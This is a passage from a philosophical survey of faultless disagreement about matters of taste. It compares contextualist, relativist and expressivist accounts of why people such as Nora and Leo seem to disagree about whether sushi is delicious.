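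Agreement is just as hard to explain. MacFarlane imagines that Sam and Sal both like raisins and call them tasty, though neither thinks the other likes them. They agree that raisins are tasty. But they do not agree that raisins taste good to Sam, since Sal doesn't believe that, or that they taste good to Sal or to both of them. The word "nearby", which plainly depends on the speaker's situation, works differently. Ferrari and Wright (2017), in *Talking with Vultures*, discuss a case from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne in which a man in Los Angeles and a man in Oslo each say that there is an excellent Japanese restaurant nearby. We can report that both men said this, but not that they agree that there is one nearby.

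Contextualists can point out that "No" does not always reject what the other person has asserted. If someone tells you that your wife is very beautiful, you might reply "No, we're not married", which rejects something the speaker took for granted. But Leo says "No, it isn't delicious", which negates the sentence Nora used. If he means only that he would not use that sentence himself, then "That's not true, but apples are tasty" should be an acceptable reply to "Apples are tasty", but it sounds like a contradiction.

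Another suggestion is that two people disagree whenever one uses a sentence and the other uses its negation, whatever each says by it. On this view, someone who says "I'm a doctor" disagrees with anyone else who says "I'm not a doctor". MacFarlane doubts that this is a kind of disagreement at all, and notes that Jason Stanley, the philosopher he is answering, concedes that it counts far too many cases as disagreement.

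### A standard for the whole table

A contextualist could instead say that "delicious" refers to a standard for everyone in the conversation. Nora would then be saying that sushi tastes good to both her and Leo, and Leo would be denying it. That restores the contradiction, but it makes Nora wrong, because Leo hates sushi. On this view, she should also withdraw her claim as soon as she learns that he hates it, yet people commonly keep calling a food delicious after learning that a companion dislikes it.

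Capraru, in *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*, develops a version that treats the two more evenly. Sushi counts as delicious by the shared standard only if it is delicious by both personal standards, and as not delicious only if it is delicious by neither. Since Nora and Leo differ, it counts as neither. Nora says that sushi counts as delicious by the shared standard and Leo says that it counts as not delicious, so both claims are false. The claims conflict because they could not both be true, but neither person is closer to the truth.

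Capraru wants shared standards because people act on one another's taste judgements. If Nora's friends share her palate, her recommendation will lead them to a meal they enjoy, and it is natural to explain this by saying that she told them something true. The same words would be a poor guide for Leo. This account fits the use of taste judgements as recommendations, but it is an odd way to make Nora and Leo's disagreement faultless, since it implies that both have asserted something false. We do not call two people faultless when they both guess wrongly at the number of chairs in a room, even if their guesses are equally far from the truth.

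All these accounts also have difficulty explaining disagreement between people who are not talking to each other. MacFarlane describes overhearing some ten-year-olds who find certain knock-knock jokes funny, and thinking that they are wrong. If the standard belongs to a conversation, he and the children have no common standard to disagree about, because he is not part of theirs. Widening the group that shares a standard to include everyone who might ever differ would solve this, but then nobody could know enough about the group's tastes to call anything delicious.

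### Taking it for granted that tastes are alike

Dan López de Sa keeps the simple contextualist truth conditions and adds a presupposition, something speakers take for granted in making a claim. If you say "It was John who infected the computer", you take it for granted that somebody infected it. López de Sa proposes that anyone who calls a food delicious takes it for granted that the people in the conversation have relevantly similar tastes. If Nora and Leo had such similar tastes, sushi would taste good to both or to neither, so one of them would be wrong. On his account, they seem to disagree because they would really disagree in any conversation where this presupposition held.

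Baker objects that speakers do not react to a presupposition of shared tastes as they normally do to a presupposition. Someone who hears that it was John who infected the computer can protest, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that anyone had infected it." But it would be strange for Leo to answer Nora with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we had the same tastes." Teresa Marques and Manuel García-Carpintero, who defend contextualism in *Disagreement about Taste*, reply that ordinary speakers may not realise that what they say depends on a standard, and if they don't, they would hardly notice presupposing a shared one.

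They have a different reason for thinking that López de Sa's account is incomplete. When people discover that a presupposition has failed, the disagreement usually disappears. Suppose one person says "He is Scottish" about a man in view, and another says "He is not Scottish" about a man they were discussing earlier. Once they notice the mix-up, they have nothing left to dispute. In *Disagreeing in context*, Marques (2015) gives a similar case. Didi calls Mary rich because she has won a million dollars, but Naomi, who doesn't think a million is much, says that Mary isn't rich. Didi can remove the apparent contradiction by saying that Mary is rich by Didi's standard and that Naomi evidently has another. But two excellent cooks who differ over whether cow's tongue is disgusting or delicious still seem to disagree after making their different tastes explicit.

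MacFarlane makes the same point about people who have known for years that their tastes differ. They don't assume that they are alike, yet they can still dispute whether liquorice is tasty. López de Sa's proposal therefore works best for strangers, or for friends who did not expect their tastes to differ. He agrees that any disagreement that continues once people are fully aware of the difference needs another explanation, probably a practical one.

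### Disputing how to use the word

The linguist Chris Barker discusses how people sometimes use a sentence to settle what a vague word should mean. Suppose everybody can see exactly how tall Yasser is, and a newcomer asks what counts as short around here. If someone answers "Yasser is short", the newcomer learns nothing about Yasser's height, but does learn where the speaker draws the line. If someone else says "No, he isn't", the two are disputing where to draw it.

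Timothy Sundell applies this idea to taste. Nora and Leo may both be saying something true about sushi, each by their own standard, while arguing over which standard the conversation should use. This would explain why they can keep arguing even though they know all about each other's palates. Similarly, friends choosing a restaurant for a party might argue about whether a place is "good" when they know what the food is like and are really deciding whether to give more weight to spice or to comfort.

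Like the conversational standards, this is hard to apply to people who never meet. One diner in Lisbon and another in Osaka can disagree about sushi without negotiating over anything. Mark Richard, a philosopher who defends relativism about words like "rich", adds that speakers do not think they are refining the use of a word. Marques and García-Carpintero grant that he may be right about people's unreflective impressions, but reply that they are considering only the disagreement that still seems to remain once people understand that such words depend on a standard. Marques thinks the more pressing question is why anyone should care which standard is adopted. If Naomi and Didi can each keep their own idea of who is rich, it is unclear why Nora and Leo do not do the same with "delicious".

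### Wanting others to share one's taste

The contextualist's remaining option is to explain the disagreement as a conflict of attitudes. What Nora and Leo say may be compatible, but they also express attitudes that clash. The difficulty, familiar from Stevenson's account of disagreement in attitude, is that both can get what they want if Nora eats the sushi and Leo leaves it.

Marques and García-Carpintero answer with an example in which two food critics disagree about which restaurant is better, Noma or Mugaritz. If each critic wanted only to eat at their own favourite, their desires would not conflict. But if one wants *us* to prefer Noma and the other wants *us* to prefer Mugaritz, their desires cannot both be satisfied. Marques and García-Carpintero call such desires *de nobis*, Latin for "about us", and suggest that people who make taste judgements typically have them.

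They support this with research on how people cooperate. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose A or B without consulting each other. They get 100 euros if both choose A, 10 euros if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A is obviously the sensible choice, but standard decision theory has trouble explaining why. Each player does best by matching the other, so a player who expected B should choose B, and the theory gives neither player a reason to expect A. The problem disappears if the players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" If people naturally think this way when they act together, they may also have desires about what their group should like.

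Most people who disagree about sushi have no obvious need to converge, unlike critics who are ranking restaurants together. Marques conjectures that human beings came to hear a conflict in different likings because they evolved in groups whose members had to coordinate what they ate and avoided, and that they still hear one when they have no need to coordinate. This would cover the diners in Lisbon and Osaka. It would also explain why disagreements about who is rich fade more easily, since people seldom need to feel the same way about wealth. Marques and García-Carpintero predict that a disagreement about who is rich will persist when something practical is at stake, such as who should pay a tax.

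The proposal explains well why people argue about taste, but it is less convincing as an account of what their disagreement consists in. Nora may be delighted that Leo hates sushi, because she gets his share. She doesn't want them both to like it, but if she says it is delicious and he says it isn't, they still seem to disagree. Marques's conjecture can explain why an onlooker would hear a conflict between them, but accepting that explanation means giving up the claim that they really have opposed desires.

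A conflict of desires also doesn't explain why Leo says "That's false". Marques and García-Carpintero suggest that he does so because of a mistake about meaning. On their account, people unreflectively treat "delicious" as if it stood for a single property that doesn't vary with anyone's taste, much as they treated "simultaneous" before physicists discovered that simultaneity depends on a frame of reference. MacFarlane objects that this loses the main advantage of contextualism. The reason for rejecting absolutism was that it made ordinary speakers badly mistaken about taste. If contextualists also have to say that speakers are mistaken, and even about their own words, absolutism begins to look simpler.

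In *Faultless Disagreement*, Zakkou (2019) tries to give contextualists something closer to a clash of beliefs. She argues that Nora says only that sushi is tasty by her own standard, but also conveys that her standard is superior. Leo conveys the same about his, and these two messages contradict each other. Unlike López de Sa's presupposition, this one does not fail when the parties learn that they differ. But it is hard to reconcile with parity. If Nora means to convey that her palate is better than Leo's, she is no longer treating his opinion as equal to hers, and at least one of them has conveyed something untrue.

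### Relativism and the charge of mistake

Relativists need none of these repairs, because on their view Leo denies the same proposition that Nora asserts. Ferrari and Wright, who are not relativists themselves, explain the view's appeal by listing three plausible assumptions: that taste judgements have truth conditions, that people who dispute them disagree about a single proposition, and that the world does not settle whether that proposition is true. Relativists can keep all three, whereas expressivists give up the first, contextualists the second, and absolutists the third.

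They may not be able to keep faultlessness as well. Richard, Wright and Paul Boghossian have all objected that they cannot. Dugas (2018) sets out Boghossian's version in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. Applied to Nora and Leo, it runs as follows.

1. Nora judges that sushi is delicious, and this is true by her standard.
2. So she can also judge that it is true that sushi is delicious.
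3. She must then judge that it is false that sushi is not delicious.
4. She must therefore judge that anyone who thinks sushi is not delicious is making a mistake.
5. Leo thinks so, so Nora must judge that Leo is making a mistake.

Leo can reason in the same way about Nora. Someone who adopted no standard might see their opinions as equally good, but Nora and Leo each have a standard and cannot set it aside when they judge sushi. The argument resembles Wright's Simple Deduction, but it is explicitly about how things look to the parties themselves.

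A relativist could try to avoid this problem by judging each belief by the speaker's own standard. Nora can then call Leo's belief accurate, since it is true by his standard, rather than mistaken. But it becomes unclear what they disagree about. MacFarlane compares one person who accepts at two o'clock that Joe is sitting with another who rejects the same undated proposition at three. They have opposite attitudes to one proposition but do not disagree, because each is concerned with a different time. If the accuracy of Nora's belief depends only on her standard, and the accuracy of Leo's only on his, they seem not to disagree either.

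So relativists face a dilemma. If the assessor's standard determines whether a taste judgement is true, Nora and Leo must each call the other mistaken. If the speaker's standard does, they have nothing to disagree about.

### The relativist's reply

Dugas suggests how a relativist can resist the fourth step of Boghossian's argument. For Kölbel, who defends relativism, a person makes a mistake by believing something that is not true by their *own* standard. Nora can judge that Leo's belief is false by her standard, but it does not follow that he has made a mistake in Kölbel's sense, because his belief is true by the standard he is supposed to follow. Boghossian's argument works only if a belief that is false by Nora's standard is a mistake for anyone who holds it, and a relativist has no reason to accept that.

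Dugas nevertheless gives a separate argument that Nora and Leo do not disagree on Kölbel's account. If they contradict each other, their beliefs cannot both be true. But according to relativists, both beliefs can be true, so Nora and Leo do not contradict each other. A relativist should answer that this argument fails because "both true" means different things in its two premises. The beliefs are contradictory because no single standard makes both true, but each is true by its own holder's standard, so neither Nora nor Leo breaks Kölbel's rule.

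MacFarlane replies more carefully by separating several meanings of "faultless disagreement". In one sense, two people disagree when their beliefs are non-cotenable, meaning that neither could adopt the other's belief without changing their mind. In a stronger sense, they disagree when the accuracy of one belief rules out the accuracy of the other. Being faultless can mean having good grounds for a belief, believing something true, having an accurate belief, or breaking none of the rules that govern belief and assertion.

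Some combinations are of little interest. Two people can always have good grounds for opposite beliefs, even about the age of the earth. Others are impossible on any view. Nora cannot coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true". The combinations that matter are these:

- **Speaker relativism** allows Nora's and Leo's beliefs both to be accurate, but they disagree only in the sense that their beliefs are non-cotenable.
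- **Assessor relativism** makes them disagree in the stronger sense, because no assessor can count both beliefs as accurate. They are faultless in the sense that neither has broken a rule, since each believes only what is true by their own standard.

MacFarlane answers the dilemma by accepting that Nora must call Leo's belief inaccurate but denying that this means he did anything wrong. He also admits that disagreements about taste are less robust than disagreements about facts. When two people disagree about the age of the earth, their beliefs cannot both be accurate, even if each person assesses only their own belief. But Nora's belief about sushi can be accurate as she assesses it while Leo's is accurate as he assesses it.

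The reply meets the objection as Boghossian states it, but it is less clear that it delivers parity. Nora can recognise that Leo has followed the rules as well as she has, and can even work out whether her own belief is accurate by his standard. But she still has to say that she is the one who is right about sushi. If being inaccurate by her standard is a defect in Leo's belief, she must regard his belief as worse than hers. If it is not a defect, the assessor relativist's view is close to Wright's proposal that an opinion about taste can be false without fault, and the relative standards explain less of why the disagreement is faultless.

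### Why say "No" to a relative truth?

Isidora Stojanovic raises a different worry, which Capraru takes up. Suppose Leo fully understands that sushi is delicious by Nora's standard and not by his, and that there is nothing more to its being delicious. He then knows that Nora has spoken correctly by her standard, so his "No" seems as pointless as replying "No, I don't" when she says that she likes sushi. The relativist might answer that people do not realise that the proposition they dispute is only relatively true. But Capraru points out that if relativists may assume that speakers misunderstand their own words, contextualists may assume it too, and an apparent disagreement is then no longer strong evidence for relativism.

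MacFarlane tries to show that Leo can have a reason to contradict Nora while knowing that the accuracy of her assertion depends on who assesses it. He starts from the idea that anyone who asserts something commits to defending its accuracy if challenged. Leo may challenge Nora's assertion because it is inaccurate as he assesses it, and she can defend it to her own satisfaction because it is accurate as she assesses it. Neither will persuade the other, so the exchange could go on indefinitely.

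Such an exchange may serve a purpose, even if it looks futile. MacFarlane asks what we would lose if nobody ever called a food delicious or a joke funny, and people reported only their own likes and dislikes. We would certainly argue less, but people benefit from having similar tastes and senses of humour. They also find controversy uncomfortable, so by contradicting Nora, Leo puts some pressure on both of them to bring their tastes into line. He could not do this by just reporting his dislike.

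This is very close to the coordination account that Marques and García-Carpintero offer on behalf of contextualism. Both sides can say that people argue about taste because they want to share it. The relativist has the advantage of explaining why people contradict each other's words when they argue. But the practical pressure to converge does not by itself show that taste judgements are true relative to an assessor, since a contextualist can explain the same pressure. To choose between the theories, we need a case where they make different predictions about what people should say.

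### MacFarlane's retraction rule

Observing when people call food delicious will not provide such a case. When Nora says that sushi is delicious, she is both the speaker and the person assessing the claim, so her assertion is permissible under every theory that ties its truth to her taste. The speaker's taste differs from the assessor's only when someone looks back at an earlier assertion after their taste has changed.

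MacFarlane therefore adds a rule for retracting assertions to the rule for making them. Suppose a person asserted a proposition in one situation, has not yet retracted it, and is now in another. The person must retract the assertion if the proposition is not true as asserted in the first situation and assessed from the second. People retract an assertion by saying "I take that back". This cancels their commitment to defend the assertion, and others can no longer rely on their word for it.

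You may have to retract an assertion even though you were reasonable to make it. Suppose you have good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch and say so, and then Aunt Sally calls to say that he has broken his leg. You should take back what you said, though you did nothing wrong in saying it. An assessor relativist says something similar about taste. At ten, Joey loves fish sticks and says that they are tasty, but at twenty he can't stand them. On the relativist's view, he broke no rule at ten, but he must now take back what he said because it is false by his present standard. If his taste had stayed the same and the manufacturer had ruined the recipe, he could stand by his old assertion.

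The rule applies directly to Leo, who once said that sushi was not delicious and a year later finds that he enjoys it. The theories give him different instructions:

- **Contextualism:** Leo said that sushi did not taste good by the standard he had then. That was true and still is, so he need not take it back.
- **Speaker relativism:** Leo must now call the proposition he asserted false, but his assertion was accurate by the standard he had when he made it, so he need not take it back either.
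- **Assessor relativism:** The proposition he asserted is false by his present standard, so he must take it back.

MacFarlane thinks that people judge their past taste claims by their present tastes, as assessor relativism requires. Looking back on his childhood praise of fish sticks, he would say that he had been wrong. He would not say that they were tasty then but no longer are, since that would mean the fish sticks had changed. Nor would he say that he had meant only that they were tasty to him, since as a child he took himself to be disagreeing with adults who said they weren't tasty.

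A contextualist might try to explain this by saying that people who call a food tasty are predicting what would please them if their palates were better educated. The older Joey would then have learned that his prediction was wrong. MacFarlane answers with the case of Sam, who signs up for a four-week course in tasting apples. His instructor has assured him that it will completely change his tastes. On the first day, she gives him four apples and asks which is tastiest. If the question were about his future palate, he should say that he has no idea, but he will more likely pick the one he likes best.

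Marques and García-Carpintero reject the rule itself. They think a sincere and reflective speaker whose tastes have changed can rationally decline to retract what they said. If they are right, assessor relativism posits an obligation that nobody has. But if MacFarlane is right, contextualists have to explain why people withdraw statements that were true when they made them.

Absolutists also predict that Leo will take back his old verdict, because he now thinks it was false all along. Assessor relativists differ from them in claiming that Leo did nothing wrong in giving it. Speaker relativists also expect people in Leo's position to call their earlier statement false, so finding that they do would not favour assessor relativism over speaker relativism. To test the rule, experimenters have to ask whether Leo must take the statement back, and some have since put questions of this kind to ordinary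 speakers.

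## Taste judgements as expressions of liking

Contextualists and relativists agree that Nora's verdict on sushi is a belief, which is true or false by some standard. Expressivists think it is not really a belief. On their view, a taste judgement expresses an attitude, such as liking the taste, and does not describe a fact about the sushi or the speaker.

Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. Someone who says "It's raining" expresses her belief that it is raining, but she reports the weather, not her belief. In *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, Ninan (2024) adopts a definition of expressing from Malte Willer and Chris Kennedy. A speech act expresses a state of mind if the rules for performing it require the speaker to be in that state. Under these rules, people may say that it is raining only if they believe it, and may call sushi delicious only if they like it.

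The view that taste judgements express liking gives a simple explanation of faultless disagreement. Nora likes sushi and Leo dislikes it, and these attitudes conflict because one person could not coherently hold both. But neither of them is in error, because likes and dislikes cannot be true or false, though Nora could be wrong about whether she likes sushi. If this view is right, then when Leo comes to call sushi delicious a year later, the change is basically in what he likes.

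### Kölbel's dilemma

Kölbel objects that expressivists can explain either the disagreement or the absence of error, but not both. His argument depends on whether taste judgements are subject to logic.

Suppose that they don't. Then "Sushi is delicious" is like "Yum!", and Leo cannot deny it, just as "Yuck!" does not deny "Yum!". The philosopher A. J. Ayer, who held a similar view about ethics, concluded that people cannot really dispute questions of value. The view also makes it hard to explain how taste sentences work inside longer ones. Someone who has never tried the dessert can say "If the crème caramel was delicious, Bina will be pleased", so "the crème caramel was delicious" does not express a liking there. Yet it must mean the same there as it does on its own, or we could not combine the conditional with "The crème caramel was delicious" and conclude that Bina will be pleased. Philosophers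 call this the Frege–Geach problem.

Now suppose that taste judgements do obey logic. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, two leading expressivists about ethics, tried to solve the Frege–Geach problem by developing what Harold describes as a logic for attitudes, which lets people draw inferences from complex attitudes as they do from complex beliefs. With such a logic, people can deny that sushi is delicious, or suppose that it is and infer what follows. But they can also follow Kölbel's proof that either Nora or Leo has made a mistake. Saying that taste judgements are never true doesn't block the proof, because the proof doesn't need the word "true".

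However, besides logic, the proof relies on the principle that if sushi is not delicious, it is a mistake to judge that it is delicious. Expressivists can therefore ask what people are doing when they call someone else's taste judgement a mistake. If calling it a mistake also expresses an attitude, Nora may not have that attitude towards Leo's judgement.

### Adding to a stock of shared attitudes

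In *On the Insufficiency of Taste Expressivism*, Zouhar discusses Lenny Clapp's theory that taste sentences have just enough content for people to reason with them. On this theory, anyone who understands "Sushi is delicious" knows that it would be true if sushi were one of the delicious things, so people can use it in conditionals and other longer sentences. But it does not express a complete proposition, because neither the meaning of "delicious" nor any fact about the world determines which things are delicious.

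Clapp explains the disagreement by extending the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, in which speakers build up a stock of shared assumptions as they talk. Clapp adds a stock of shared attitudes. When Nora calls sushi delicious, she proposes that she and Leo add a liking for sushi to their shared attitudes. Leo's "No, it isn't" rejects this and proposes the opposite attitude. They can't share both attitudes, although neither has said anything false.

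Zouhar doubts that a sentence can have the in-between status that Clapp gives it. Calling something capable of being true or false normally means that we can conceive of a situation in which it would be one or the other, and on Clapp's theory there is no such situation. How Clapp would block Kölbel's proof is also unclear. He can say that nobody mistakenly believes an untrue proposition about sushi, because there is no complete proposition to believe. But if people can reason with "Sushi is not delicious", they can also reason with "If sushi is not delicious, it is a mistake to judge that it is", and Clapp needs a separate reason to reject that principle. His model also does not cover Beddor's silent diners, because it is about conversations and they never propose anything to each other.

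### Asserting one thing and expressing another

In *Faultless Disagreement, Assertions and the Affective-Expressive Dimension of Judgments of Taste*, Buekens (2011) avoids the dilemma by separating what speakers assert from what they express. Someone who says that a roller coaster is fun asserts that it is fun by his own standard. This proposition has an ordinary logic, so there is no Frege–Geach problem. He also expresses his enjoyment, and this is what conflicts with another rider's dislike.

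Buekens accepts that this rules out faultless disagreement as Kölbel defines it, because there is no proposition that one rider believes and the other denies. The dispute still seems faultless because each rider can speak with authority about his own enjoyment, and it seems to be a disagreement because they express opposite attitudes.

Contextualists would agree about what the riders assert. Buekens supports this part of his account with the rule that an assertion should put its audience in a position to know what the speaker asserts. A listener who hates roller coasters can't learn from the speaker that they are fun, but can learn that they are fun for the speaker.

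To show that the expressed attitude matters too, Buekens compares cases in which only one of the two elements is present. If the riders say "I find it fun" and "I don't find it fun at all", they assert the same things as before, but they no longer seem to be arguing. In an ice-cream parlour, one customer says "This is delicious!" and another points to a different flavour and says "No, that's delicious!" This sounds like a dispute, even though they are talking about different ice creams and both could be right on any theory. In a third case, two adults watch young Billy on a roller coaster and disagree about whether it is fun for him. Neither is expressing their own enjoyment, and one of them is wrong.

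The expressive view must still explain why people seem to disagree when they express different attitudes but not when they report them. Buekens draws on Kant's idea that someone who makes a judgement of taste speaks with "a universal voice" and lays claim to everyone's agreement. On this account, each rider is inviting the other to share his response.

Zouhar replies that taste judgements do not behave like invitations. Saying "Come and visit me. I invite you to visit me" is repetitive, but calling a cake tasty and then inviting someone to feel the same about it is not. "I reject your invitation" is also a strange reply to someone who has called a cake tasty. These tests show that calling a cake tasty is not an explicit invitation, but it could still be an indirect one. A guest who remarks that the room is cold may be indirectly asking the host to close the window, and "I accept your request"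 would be a strange reply to that too.

A more serious limitation is that Buekens sets out to explain only open disputes. If Ava and Bert disagree about the snails without saying a word, the disagreement can't depend on an attempt to win each other over.

### Why people have to taste it first

Expressivists can also point to evidence that does not concern disagreement. People who call a food delicious from their own point of view must normally have tasted it. Because of this acquaintance requirement, it is odd to say "The crème caramel is delicious, but I haven't tried it", but not "The crème caramel contains cardamom, but I haven't tried it". Expressivists can explain the requirement naturally, since they think such speakers are expressing a liking for the taste, and nobody can like a taste they have never experienced.

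Ninan compares this explanation with two that don't depend on what speakers express. One is that people should assert only what they know, and normally have to taste a food to know whether it is delicious. The other is that someone who calls a dessert delicious presupposes having tasted it, just as someone who says "Sue stopped smoking" presupposes that Sue used to smoke. Both explanations work for simple sentences, including negative ones. People also need to have tasted the crème caramel to say that it is *not* delicious.

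The explanation based on knowledge has more trouble with complex sentences. Suppose a guest has tried one of two desserts and loved it, but doesn't know which it was. He can say that either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious, and his listeners will infer that he has tasted at least one of them. The explanation doesn't predict this inference. The guest doesn't know of either dessert that it is delicious, so a rule about what such knowledge requires doesn't imply that he has tasted either.

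The explanation based on presupposition fails for sentences such as "Either the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't", which anyone can say without having tried the dessert. On the usual account, a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. If the speaker hasn't tried the dessert, both halves of the sentence would be neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how the whole could be true.

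It is also acceptable to say "I believe the crème caramel is delicious, but I haven't tried it yet". Ninan concludes that speakers must have tasted a food to assert that it is delicious, but that they can believe it is delicious, and it can be delicious, without their having tasted it.

### Ninan's rule for assertion

Ninan's own theory starts with a person's categorical standard of taste, a function χ that assigns 1 to each food the person has tasted and liked and 0 to each food they have tasted and not liked. It assigns nothing to foods they have not tried. A complete extension of χ keeps the existing values and assigns either 1 or 0 to every untried food. If there are *n* untried foods, there are 2ⁿ complete extensions.

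A person may assert a sentence only if they believe it and it holds on every complete extension of their record. Suppose there are three desserts on a table. You liked the crème caramel, didn't like the sponge cake, and haven't tried the apple tart. Your record then has two complete extensions, one in which you like the tart and one in which you don't.

| Sentence | Holds if you like the tart? | Holds if you don't? | May you assert it? |
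|---|---|---|---|
| The crème caramel is delicious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tart is delicious | Yes | No | No |
| The tart is not delicious | No | Yes | No |
| The tart is delicious or it isn't | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The crème caramel or the tart is delicious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly one of the desserts is delicious | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows why people normally have to taste all the desserts on the table before they can say how many are delicious. The rule also implies that "not delicious" need not express disgust. Someone who has tasted the sponge cake and felt indifferent may say it is not delicious.

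This partly answers Kölbel. Ninan treats words like "not" and "or" as ordinary logic does, so people can use taste sentences inside longer ones. His rule also allows Nora to call sushi delicious and Leo to deny it, although no single person's record could permit both assertions. But Kölbel's proof concerns whether Nora or Leo has judged mistakenly, and someone can follow the rules for assertion and still be mistaken.

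Ninan calls his theory lightweight expressivism because it is compatible with several accounts of when taste sentences are true. A contextualist could combine it with the view that "The tart is delicious" is true if the speaker is disposed to like the tart, whether or not they have tried it. On this view, if you praised the tart without tasting it, you might say something true that you had no right to assert. A relativist could use the assessor's disposition instead, and a pure expressivist could deny that the sentence is ever true or false. The acquaintance requirement is therefore good evidence for expressivism's positive claim, that taste judgements express likings, but not for its negative claim, that they do not describe facts.

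### Why moral disagreements seem different

The philosopher Eriksson argues that expressivism, better known as a theory of moral judgement, faces a difficulty when it is extended to taste. We usually think that at least one person is at fault when two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, but not when they disagree about whether chocolate is delicious. Expressivism treats both disagreements as conflicts of attitude, so it seems implausible about morality if people regard such conflicts as faultless, and implausible about taste if they don't.

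An expressivist about taste alone can escape the dilemma. But they still have to explain why people find no fault in conflicts of taste, since people do criticise one another for some of their attitudes.

Eriksson's answer, as Pietroiusti (2021) summarises it, is that we think a judgement is mistaken if we are disposed to challenge it. Judging that something is wrong partly consists in being disposed to challenge people who judge otherwise. Someone who judges that chocolate is delicious may also have such a disposition, but it is not part of the judgement. Relatedly, Eriksson notes that people give moral advice by their own standard, even when they know the other person has a different one, but often consider what the other person likes when recommending a restaurant.

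This suggests a reply to Kölbel's dilemma. If thinking that Leo is mistaken is just being disposed to challenge him, Nora can reason logically about sushi, judge that it is delicious, and still not think that Leo is mistaken. She would not accept the principle about mistakes in matters of taste.

However, people often think that someone is mistaken without wanting to challenge them. A train passenger who overhears a stranger give the wrong date for a battle may not want to correct him. Eriksson could say that the passenger is disposed to challenge him but refrains out of politeness. But the same might be true of a diner who politely lets a remark about sushi pass.

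Pietroiusti criticises the claim that moral judgements and taste judgements differ in this way. He finds no substantial difference in Eriksson's reasons for thinking that the disposition to challenge is part of a moral judgement but only contingently connected with a taste judgement. For example, some people will argue at length with anyone who puts ketchup on a good steak, while some who think it wrong to eat meat never challenge those who do. Eriksson could attribute such cases to the personalities of the people involved, but he would then need an independent way to tell what belongs to the judgement and what belongs to the person.

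Harold distinguishes moral attitudes from aesthetic ones by the inferences people draw from them, so his distinction does not require a disposition to challenge anyone. It might show that these are two kinds of attitude, but we would still need to know why opponents seem to be at fault only in moral disagreements.

### Preferences with the person removed

Expressivists also need to say exactly when two attitudes conflict. For disagreements about food, Wyatt starts by removing the particular person from each preference, as he did for the diners with natto and kimchi. He calls the resulting relation type-noncotenability, and we can test Nora's and Leo's preferences for it in three steps.

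1. State each preference in full. Nora prefers that Nora taste sushi rather than not. Leo prefers that Leo not taste it.
2. Remove the particular person. Nora's preference becomes a preference for tasting sushi oneself, and Leo's becomes a preference for not tasting it oneself.
3. Ask whether one rational person could have both of the resulting preferences at once, without changing her mind. If not, the original preferences are type-noncotenable.

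Nobody could coherently have both preferences in step 2, so Nora and Leo disagree. The preferences concern flavour, other things being equal, so Nora and Leo would still disagree if Nora had just eaten a large dinner.

Suppose now that Nora and Leo are at a buffet, where she takes sushi, he takes noodles, and both have what they want. They still disagree by Wyatt's test, because it does not depend on whether both preferences can be satisfied. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* defends a stricter account, on which people with different attitudes disagree only if a project they share gives at least one of them a reason to change their attitude. Nora and Leo share no such project at the buffet, so on this account they do not disagree, though they might if they were choosing one dish for a party. The stricter account explains well why differences in taste matter more when people have to choose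 together. But Wyatt's account fits better with the impression that Nora and Leo disagree about sushi even while both are eating happily.

However, the test cannot serve as a general account of disagreement. Suppose Nora believes she is in Lisbon and Leo believes he is not in Lisbon. If we remove the particular person from each belief, one person could not coherently hold both, yet Nora and Leo may agree about where each of them is. Wyatt allows for this by suggesting that different attitudes, such as beliefs and preferences, may conflict in different ways. This suggestion doesn't help with Beddor's taxi passengers, whose wishes for different seats are also preferences, so Wyatt still has to restrict his account to matters of taste.

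Wyatt's account does make it easier for Nora to see Leo's opinion as equal to her own. Much like Boghossian, he accepts that people who disagree about whether something is true will each think the other is mistaken. But if Nora recognises that she and Leo differ only in their preferences, she has no reason to think that he has made a mistake.

### "That's not true"

People nevertheless call each other's claims about food true or false, and Zouhar bases an objection to expressivism on this. A guest dislikes one of her host's home-made cakes but politely says that it is tasty. The host replies, "That's not true", and points out that she looked dissatisfied when she swallowed it. He is accusing her of saying something false, not giving his own opinion of the cake, and the accusation would make no sense if she had only expressed an attitude.

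Zouhar prefers a contextualist explanation. The guest has said that the cake is tasty for her, which entails that she likes its flavour, and the host denies both. When Nora and Leo argue about sushi, both say something true, but they reveal attitudes that no one person could hold together. Zouhar can therefore explain their disagreement by their attitudes, without adding a special expressive meaning.

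In *Explaining disagreement*, Eriksson argues against several ways of combining contextualism with disagreement in attitude. He thinks they miss some disagreements, don't explain why the impression of disagreement is so robust, or locate the disagreement in the wrong place. The last problem seems to affect Zouhar's account. When Leo says "No, it isn't", he seems to reject what Nora said about sushi, not just an attitude her words reveal.

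Zouhar's example may also show less than he thinks. If the host loved the cake, it would be strange for him to answer "This is tasty" with "That's not true", because he would seem to be criticising his own baking. "You don't mean that" would be more natural. The host in the original example may be making the same accusation of insincerity in looser words, and expressivists can easily explain why it is insincere to express a liking that one doesn't have.

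But Leo knows that Nora likes sushi, so he isn't accusing her of insincerity when he says "That's false". Expressivists can borrow Wright's suggestion that calling an opinion about taste false may only register disagreement. They would still need "false" to work normally in arguments, which means giving taste judgements a logic and so answering Kölbel's proof.

### Combining expressivism with relativism

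Berškytė and Stevens (2022), in *Faultless disagreement without contradiction*, combine the two approaches in a theory they call expressive-relativism. Suppose that Yvonne says that roller coasters are fun and Wendy says that they aren't. As relativists hold, Wendy denies the same proposition that Yvonne asserts, and each says something true by her own standard, so neither is at fault. But each also expresses an attitude, and they disagree because these attitudes clash.

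They think relativists need this addition because of an objection by the logician Gottlob Frege, who argued that if opinions were true only for the people who held them, different people's opinions could not contradict each other. Lasersohn's relativist definition of contradiction seems to avoid the problem. In essence, two propositions contradict each other if no standard makes both true and none makes both false, so Yvonne and Wendy do contradict each other. Berškytė and Stevens reply that this shows only that neither woman could consistently accept both propositions, not that Yvonne's acceptance of one conflicts with Wendy's acceptance of the other, because they judge by different standards. They therefore hold that propositions about taste contradict each other only relative to a single standard.

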